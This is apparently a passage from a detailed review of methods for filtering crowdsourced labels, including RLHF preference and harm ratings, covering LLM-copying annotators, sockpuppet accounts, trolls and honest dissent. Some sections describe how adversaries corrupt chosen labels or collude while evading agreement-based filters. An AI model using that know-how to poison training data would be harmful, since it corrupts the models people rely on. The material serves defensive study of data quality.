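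Labels copied from an accurate model may be better than the annotators' own, unless the project wanted human opinions. The danger is that everyone who copies the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose six of ten annotators copy a model that is right 90% of the time. The six win every majority vote, so the vote is only as accurate as the model. They also always agree with one another, while two independent people with 90% accuracy agree on only 82% of yes-or-no questions. A filter that uses agreement to measure quality will therefore rate the copiers highest.

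Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by having the project label the questions with a language model too. Their score measures how much two annotators agree beyond what the model's answer $z$ explains. For yes-or-no questions on which honest answers tend to agree, it is in effect

$$\sum_a \big[P(\hat y_i = a,\ \hat y_j = a \mid z) - P(\hat y_i = a \mid z)\,P(\hat y_j = a \mid z)\big],$$

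averaged over the values of $z$. The first term is how often annotators $i$ and $j$ agree on the same question, and the second is how often their answers to two different questions match.

For example, suppose the model calls 100 comments toxic, but people consider only 60 of them toxic. Two careful annotators always agree on the same comment, but their answers to two different comments match only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, so their score is $1 - 0.52 = 0.48$. An annotator who copies the model always answers "toxic". That matches a careful annotator's answer 60% of the time, whether they label the same comment or different ones, so the copier's score is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

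Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some annotators in a set of real human labels with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, others answered at random, and others nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a method ranks a random real annotator above a random cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Simple agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Same score without the model's labels | Score with the model's labels |
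|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The gain was large for preferences and small for the other tasks. It also depends on guessing which model the cheaters use, because one model's labels often failed to explain the agreement between another model and people. The method needs repeated labels and can't reliably catch annotators who blend their own answers with the model's.

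If each item gets only one label, a project could instead use known-answer questions that popular models get wrong. An annotator who copies a model's answers would fail all of them. Even if good-faith annotators got 40% of these questions wrong, only about 1% would fail five out of five. Such questions will become harder to find as models improve.

### Counting accounts or counting labels

A project that combines labels must decide how much weight to give each account. Suppose there are nine good-faith annotators, who supply 1,000 labels each, and one adversary. The adversary's share of the total weight depends on the attack and the weighting.

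| Adversary's accounts and labels | Equal weight per account | Equal weight per label | At most 1,000 labels per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account, 1,000 labels | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 account, 9,000 labels | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 9 accounts, 1,000 labels in total | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 accounts, 9,000 labels in total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Giving each account equal weight limits the influence of an adversary who submits many labels, as in Dawson and Polikar's experiment, but rewards opening more accounts. Giving each label equal weight removes the benefit of extra accounts but rewards submitting more labels. Capping each account's total weight stops either attack on its own, because the adversary needs both extra accounts and extra labels to gain weight, but it also wastes work by honest people who label a lot.

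Estimated labels make extra accounts more powerful. In the three-stage method, an account with 100 real labels gets the full 10,000 votes, most of them estimated by its model. A project using the method should therefore require a minimum number of real labels before an account can vote, or give less weight to accounts with few real labels.

If a script or a language model produces the labels, producing 9,000 takes little more effort than producing 1,000, and an adversary's main obstacle is opening accounts. Platforms can make this harder with identity checks and monitoring, but annotators may object. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about data collection on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

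### Penalties for conflicting labels

*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) proposes two ways to score annotators on yes-or-no tasks without knowing the correct answers. Both use only the items on which annotators disagree, and both assume that most annotators are honest.

For each disputed item, the soft penalty divides one point among everyone who answered yes and another among everyone who answered no. If four people say yes and one says no, the four get a quarter of a point each and the fifth gets a full point. An annotator's score is their average over the disputed items they labelled. The hard penalty instead gives a full point to one person on each side. It chooses these people to spread the points as evenly as possible, then adds up each annotator's points.

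The soft and hard penalties can give very different results. Suppose one account labels 900 items and nine other accounts label 100 of them each, always contradicting the first. Every item then has one yes and one no, so the soft penalty is 1 for every account. The hard penalty is 900 for the large account and 100 for each small one. Penalizing the large account more is right if it is flooding the project with bad labels. But if it belongs to a hard-working, honest annotator and the nine small accounts belong to one adversary, the filter removes the wrong person. In simulations, the soft penalty tended to work better against adversaries who labelled few items, and the hard penalty against those who labelled many.

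Jagabathula and colleagues prove guarantees for three situations. The first two concern the soft penalty and require equal workloads and many labels per item.

- If nobody is malicious, more accurate annotators receive lower penalties.
- If adversaries answer yes to everything, half of the correct answers are yes, and honest annotators are right with average probability $p$, then a perfect annotator gets a lower penalty than an adversary exactly when the honest share exceeds $1/(2p)$. This is 56% for $p = 0.9$ and 67% for $p = 0.75$.
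- If adversaries collude and know everyone's labels, $k$ of them can imitate $k$ honest annotators in reverse, and no method that relies only on the labels can tell the two groups apart. But a vote based on the hard penalty limits the damage. For example, if 100 honest annotators never make mistakes and 10,000 items are spread evenly among them, five adversaries can corrupt at most 1,000 items, however many labels they submit.

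The researchers then removed the annotators with the highest penalties from five real datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the combined labels before and after filtering with the hard penalty.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Majority vote, filtered | EM | EM, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.9% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Order of events | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
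| Bluebird | 75.9% | 75.9% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| TREC, first version | 74.1% | 81.4% | 64.7% | 78.9% |
| TREC, second version | 64.3% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 67.3% |

Most of the gain comes from one dataset, where removing two annotators raised EM's accuracy by 14 points. The results also use whichever number of removals, up to ten, worked best, and a project without the correct answers wouldn't know that number. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017), an extended version, reports an average improvement of 9.8% across six ways of combining labels, again from removing up to ten annotators.

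Both penalties require items labelled by more than one annotator. In a strict partition no items are disputed, so every penalty is zero. A project could use per-annotator models to estimate the missing labels and apply the penalties to the completed table, but the guarantees don't cover this. They assume that honest annotators err independently or never err, while the models may all make the same mistakes. Every account also has the same number of labels in the completed table, so the hard penalty can no longer detect an account that labels too many items. Extra accounts remain a problem, too. If the seven honest models from the first example predict yes for an item and the adversary's eight predict no, the soft penalty is 1/7 for each honest account and only 1/8 for each of the adversary's.

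### Annotators who are reliably wrong

Removing a bad annotator can make the combined labels worse. In one simulation by Jagabathula and colleagues, the adversaries labelled many items and always answered wrongly. Removing 15 of the 100 annotators increased EM's errors by about half, because EM had learned to reverse the adversaries' labels and now had fewer labels.

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, therefore score annotators by how informative their labels are. For two classes, the spammer score is

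$$S_j = (\text{sensitivity}_j + \text{specificity}_j - 1)^2,$$

where sensitivity is the share of true yeses that annotator $j$ labels yes, and specificity is the share of true noes that $j$ labels no. A low score marks a spammer, someone whose labels don't depend on the correct answer. If 90% of messages are safe, a person who marks everything safe is right 90% of the time but scores zero. On a yes-or-no version of the running example, a good-faith annotator who is right 90% of the time on both classes scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$. An adversary who is right 5% of the time scores $(-0.9)^2 = 0.81$, which is higher, because reversing the adversary's labels would make them 95% accurate.

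The score is unreliable for annotators who have given few labels, so Raykar and Yu rank annotators by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Computing the score requires an estimate of the correct answers, which can come from known-answer questions, repeated labels or a shared model.

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, tested this idea when most annotators are malicious. Fifty simulated users marked 200 chatbot messages as safe or unsafe, with five users per message. Helpers got 5% of their labels wrong. Some trolls reversed most of their labels, and others answered mostly at random. Ilagan used latent class analysis, which is closely related to Dawid and Skene's method, to sort the messages into two groups. The analysis doesn't identify which group is safe, so Ilagan assumed that the larger one was.

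The extra assumption let the method recover the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users reversed 95% of their labels. When 90% of the users answered at random, accuracy was poor and sometimes lower than for a majority vote. In that case, about 58% of the messages had no helper among their five users, so there was almost no information about those messages.

A shared model has the opposite weakness, because it is more robust to random answers than to agreed ones. The two approaches could therefore complement each other if a project has repeated labels and its organizers know which class is more common.

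### Annotators who corrupt a chosen few labels

An adversary can avoid a bad score by labeling honestly most of the time. Suppose honest annotators average 100 errors per 1,000 images. An adversary who labels 980 images as carefully as they do, but deliberately mislabels the 20 open-topped 4s in the batch, will average 118. About one honest annotator in 30 makes at least that many errors by chance, so a filter that catches this adversary will also remove some honest people. Yet if three of ten annotators mislabel open-topped 4s this way, at least 30% of the labels for those images will be wrong.

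One contractor told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst output to harm the model, and otherwise picked at random. Jagabathula and colleagues mention people who label the first few items carefully and the rest at random. A test given only at the start would not catch them.

Scoring annotators separately on each kind of example catches some of those who corrupt only some labels. If good-faith annotators mislabel open-topped 4s 40% of the time, the chance that a given one gets 20 out of 20 wrong is about one in 90 million. But this requires a way to group the images by the relevant feature and a trustworthy estimate of the correct labels. If the targeted examples have nothing obvious in common, only a check of individual labels can find them.

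Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared checking individual examples with checking users. Each user supplied about ten messages and labeled each one safe or unsafe, so every message had only one label. Half of the users were trolls. Like Brodley and Friedl, they checked labels against classifiers trained on other parts of the data. One filter removed every example whose label differed from the prediction, another removed every user with too many such examples, and a third did both. A softer version scored each example by a weighted average of its own plausibility and that of the user's other examples.

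The table shows the final classifier's error on clean test data. Trolls in the second and fourth columns of results misbehaved on 80% of their labels.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls reverse labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls label at random | Trolls mark subtle abuse safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
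| Users and examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Weighted score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-level methods work best, but removing whole users was never better than removing single examples, and the improvement came from combining the two. When trolls reversed labels, the combined filter caught 83% of the troll examples, though nearly half of the examples it removed were good. Each run had only 200 training examples, so losing good data matters more than it would in a large project.

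No filter helped in the last column, where trolls submitted only unsafe messages without obvious bad language and marked them all safe. Removing whole users caught 63% of the troll examples there with no false accusations, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. The researchers suspect that the filters failed partly because the data contained no correctly labeled messages of this kind, which a classifier would need to learn that the trolls' labels were wrong.

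They also used the weighted score to find bad messages, instead of bad labels, among 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. They used a safety classifier already trained on other data. Taking a user's other messages into account identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone.

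## Telling honest disagreement from corruption

Nearly all the filters described so far treat an annotator who often disagrees with the others as a likely source of bad labels. That is reasonable for handwritten digits. But when annotators judge whether a joke is offensive, how harmful a request is, or which of two answers is better, an annotator can read carefully, answer honestly and still disagree with the majority.

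### From disagreement to corruption

The reasoning behind these filters runs roughly as follows.

1. Annotator $j$ disagrees with the other annotators, or with a model trained on their labels, more often than chance would explain.
2. Each example has one correct label, which is the same for everyone.
3. The other annotators, taken together, usually give the correct label.
4. Therefore many of annotator $j$'s labels are corrupted.

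Premise 1 is hard to establish unless annotators label some of the same items, and premise 3 fails when most annotators collude. Premise 2 fails on questions of harm, offence or preference, because two people can give different labels and both be right about what they were asked. The conclusion then doesn't follow. For this reason, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

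A project can make premise 2 true by changing what it asks annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written rule. In its experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group, asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, agreed on 74% of pairwise comparisons. The second group received detailed guidelines and agreed on 94%. The third received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed on 73%. When annotators have detailed guidelines, a label that differs from the rest points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines. A project that supplies only a short definition can't assume this, even if it intended the definition as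 a rule.

A dissenter and a careless annotator can have the same agreement score, so the score can't distinguish them. Suppose a fifth of the comments in a dataset contain mild swearing. Seven annotators consider these comments inoffensive, three consider them offensive, and all ten agree about the rest. Each of the three then agrees with the majority on 80% of comments. A careless annotator who shares the majority's view but mislabels a random fifth of the comments also agrees with the majority on 80%.

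The pattern of disagreement is more informative. The three dissenters always agree with each other, while two careless annotators agree on only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of comments. But three adversaries who decided together to mark mild swearing as offensive would produce the same labels as the dissenters.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods of finding spammers on subjective tasks. Some methods were far more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed, even when they were about as accurate at identifying spammers. Spammers' answers were often less random than those of honest annotators, because some spammers gave the same answer every time.

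### Removing inconsistent annotators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a language model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these judgements don't reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by any real preference about greetings.

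To study the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had built to study disagreement. It contains 150 requests to an AI system, most of them borderline, and 100 people rated the harmfulness of every one from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For annotator $j$ and a theme $t$ with at least five requests, they computed

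$$I_{j,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } j\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } j\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates requests on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how widely the ratings vary, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

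According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The detailed results support smaller figures. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings that averaged over 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that much, or 6.6 points.

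Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% appears to add these together, since 28 out of 150 is about that share. Only the first comparison measures the effect of the filter, which changed 11% of verdicts. That is still a lot for a step that many projects would regard as routine cleaning.

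### Did the filter remove noise or opinions?

The filter may have removed people who weren't expressing stable views, leaving ratings that better reflect what people think. The inconsistencies in PRISM make this plausible, as does a test with three pairs of PluriHarms requests that ask for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

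On the other reading, the filter changed whose views count. The inconsistent annotators were systematically more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results, but their measure of inconsistency could produce part of the correlation by itself. For example, two annotators might each rate ten harmless requests and ten about drugs, and each would repeat their own ratings exactly the next day.

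| Annotator | 10 harmless requests | 5 mild drug requests | 5 dangerous drug requests | Average rating | Inconsistency on drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 | about 1.4 |

The lenient annotator distinguishes between mild and dangerous requests, and the measure counts this as inconsistency. A filter would remove this annotator and keep the strict one, who treats every question about drugs alike. PluriHarms includes requests ranging from benign to clearly harmful by design, so a theme can easily contain both.

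Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to exclude any particular demographic group. It could still exclude minority opinions, because people with the same background can disagree about harm, and a filter can remove one side without visibly changing the demographics. In Li and colleagues' analysis of the same data, personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when interactions between traits were included.

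The evidence that annotators gave unstable answers is convincing, but it comes from repeated and reworded questions, while the filter used the spread of each annotator's ratings within a theme. Distinguishing honest disagreement from corruption would require asking the removed annotators the same questions again. If they repeated their ratings, the filter removed opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model.

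### A separate correct label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, replace premise 2 with a weaker assumption, that each example has one correct label for each group of annotators. The groups might be men and women, or different age groups. If annotator $j$ belongs to group $k$ and $T_{ik}$ is that group's correct label for example $i$, the model assumes that

$$P(\hat y_{ij} = s) = \theta_j\,\mathbf 1[s = T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(s).$$

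Annotator $j$ gives their group's label with probability $\theta_j$, the annotator's competence. Otherwise they ignore the example and pick a label according to a personal habit $\xi_j$, such as nearly always answering "polite". The program estimates the competences, habits and group labels together. An annotator's estimated competence falls when they disagree with their own group, but not merely because their group disagrees with the majority.

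Suppose four people from the majority group call a message polite and one from the minority calls it rude. If each is right 90% of the time and there is only one correct label, the odds are $9^4/9 = 729$ to 1 that the message is polite. NUTMEG instead infers that it is polite for the majority and, with 90% probability, rude for the minority. But a single label now decides the minority's answer, so a careless member of a small group does more damage.

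Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated annotators with five labels per item. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct label for everyone. They then varied the number of labels per item and the minority's share of the annotators. Annotators answered at random 10% of the time, and the two groups disagreed on a fifth of the items. The table shows how often NUTMEG found the minority's correct label.

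| Labels per item | Minority is 10% | Minority is 20% | Minority is 30% | Minority is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Copying the majority's correct label would give a baseline accuracy of 80% for these figures, since the groups agreed on 80% of the items. When the minority was 10% of annotators, NUTMEG needed nine labels per item to beat that baseline. With three labels per item, 73% of the items have no label from a minority of that size.

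Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, then measured how well the classifiers predicted the range of answers within each group. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than majority vote, MACE or the unfiltered labels when the researchers grouped annotators by age, education or gender, but not by race. For offensiveness, NUTMEG made no significant difference. Many disagreements about offensiveness, such as whether a compliment containing a swear word is offensive, seemed to depend on personal taste rather than on the annotator's group.

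To use NUTMEG, projects that don't know their annotators' backgrounds could group them by how they label, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does, but colluding adversaries would then form a group too. NUTMEG would treat the answers they agreed on as that group's correct labels and rate the adversaries as highly competent. Ivey and colleagues did not test groups formed this way.

### Weighting by estimated reliability

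*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) adapts Dawid and Skene's method to RLHF data. Each annotator has a confusion matrix over three answers (the first response is better, the second is better, or they are equally good), and the average of its diagonal is the annotator's reliability. The method uses these matrices to infer the true preference for each comparison, discards the comparisons it classifies as ties, and weights the rest in training.

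To find the weight, it adds up the reliabilities of the annotators on each side and divides by the total, which gives the shares $P$ and $1-P$. It then computes

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac12\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous vote ($s = 1$) gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators ($s = 0.03$) gets 0.51. So a nearly even split still counts more than half as much as a unanimous vote, and the method does most of its filtering by discarding ties.

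Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,500 comparisons from 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (about 11,800 comparisons). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that three to five annotators judged each HelpSteer2 comparison and that their preferences clearly conflicted on 24% of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues trained two small open models from 2024 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The table shows how often each model beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

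| Dataset | Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant, though the method brought larger gains with a less stable training algorithm. In the first row's setting, weighting comparisons without estimating the true preferences scored 42.5%, below ordinary DPO. Estimating the true preferences without weighting scored 45.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing or discarding labels.

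This method doesn't really separate dissent from error. It assumes each comparison has one true preference (premise 2), although Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. The share of comparisons it treats as ties rises from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so many contested comparisons drop out of training. A higher Arena-Hard score can't show whether the discarded preferences were mistaken or merely unpopular.

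On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues used the label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator. Any gain on HelpSteer2 is therefore not evidence that knowing who gave each label helps.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on other annotators

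Filtering doesn't have to penalize disagreement, because a project can judge annotators without checking whether they agree with anyone else. Someone who fails questions with known answers, or who answers the same question differently when it is repeated, is giving poor labels whatever their opinions are. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines annotators' agreement with themselves and with others into one reliability score. A project worried about removing dissenters could put all the weight on self-agreement.

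Honest disagreement is hard to tell from corruption because careful people are inconsistent too. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowd workers labeled 200 disputed texts and labeled them again two weeks later. The tasks included judging offensiveness and answering a fairly technical question about grammar. On average, people repeated their earlier label 74% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people choosing between two chatbot responses made the same choice after three days in 68% of 75 comparisons.

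Individual annotators also differed very little in consistency. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, the least consistent person repeated 67.5% of labels and the most consistent 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. Ranking such annotators by consistency would therefore mostly reflect chance, and a 90% cutoff would remove all of them.

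Repeated questions are better at catching people who don't read the examples. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator. With 20 yes-or-no questions, rejecting anyone who repeats 12 or fewer answers would catch 87% of annotators who answer at random, but it would also reject 12% of ordinary annotators who repeat 74% of their answers.

The same consistency test misses corrupt annotators who follow a fixed rule. A spammer who marks everything safe is perfectly consistent, and so is an adversary who reverses every label. Very high consistency may even be suspicious. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared repeated readings of three Sumerian myths by one expert and three families of language models. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the parts different labels. Shvets suggests that labels as stable as the divisions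 may come from a model, though one expert is too few to set a threshold for suspicious consistency.

Known-answer questions catch spammers who mark everything safe, but they work only where the answer is beyond dispute, so they can't cover the questions on which honest people differ. They also measure something different from consistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested the two separately, using pairs of identical responses as attention checks and repeated comparisons to measure consistency. It describes the annotators as highly stable on the repeated comparisons.

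When an annotator's labels are inconsistent, it is often more sensible to attribute this to the question than to the annotator. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people were less likely to repeat a choice when they had called one response only slightly better, so it tested its models only on strong preferences. This removes weak evidence without excluding anyone's views entirely. It is harder to tell why answers to a question are unstable. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that disagreement between annotators indicates a difference of opinion if each annotator's labels are stable over time, and an ambiguous text if they are not. But when researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications had no significant relation to agreement between annotators or to annotators' consistency with themselves.

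### How far this reaches with one label per example

With one label per example, neither NUTMEG nor the method of Huang and colleagues works as intended. NUTMEG would have no second label from the same group to compare, and could estimate a person's competence only from how often they used each answer. In Huang and colleagues' method, a lone vote counts as unanimous, so every comparison that isn't a tie gets the same weight.

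Checks on one person at a time still work, because they don't require different people to label the same items. Repeating 20 questions adds only 2% to the work of someone who labels 1,000 examples. For preferences, a project can avoid these repeats by using the method in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020). If a person prefers response A to B and B to C, but C to A, at least one of the three choices is unreliable. Choosing at random produces such a circle a quarter of the time. The same person has to make all three comparisons.

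These checks can remove many careless annotators without penalising anyone for unusual opinions, but they can't identify everyone a filter is meant to catch.

| Annotator | Agrees with the majority on disputed questions | Repeats own answers | Passes known-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the majority's view | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Careful, with a minority view | Seldom | Usually | Yes |
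| Answers at random | About half the time | About half the time | No |
| Always gives the same answer | Depends on the answer | Always | No |
| Adversary who lies only on disputed questions | Seldom | Usually | Yes |

The second and last rows are the same, so any filter that removes the adversary will also remove the dissenter. As with the medical and legal annotators, more labels of the same kind won't separate the two.

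Removing a dissenting annotator does more harm when each example has only one label, because nobody else has labelled that annotator's examples. Suppose three of ten annotators consider mild swearing offensive and the project assigns comments at random. About 30% of the labels on such comments will be "offensive", and a model trained to predict probabilities can learn that opinion is divided seven to three. If a filter removes those three annotators, the model will learn that everyone finds these comments inoffensive. A classifier that gives only the most common answer would output "inoffensive" in both cases, so its accuracy against the majority label wouldn't reveal the loss.

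To exclude the adversary and keep the dissenter, project organizers need information from outside the labels, such as evidence that several accounts belong to one person. They could also decide not to collect opinions on swearing, write a detailed rule, and have a trusted person relabel a sample of each annotator's comments under that rule. Earlier labels may be unusable for the new purpose, but that doesn't make them corrupted.
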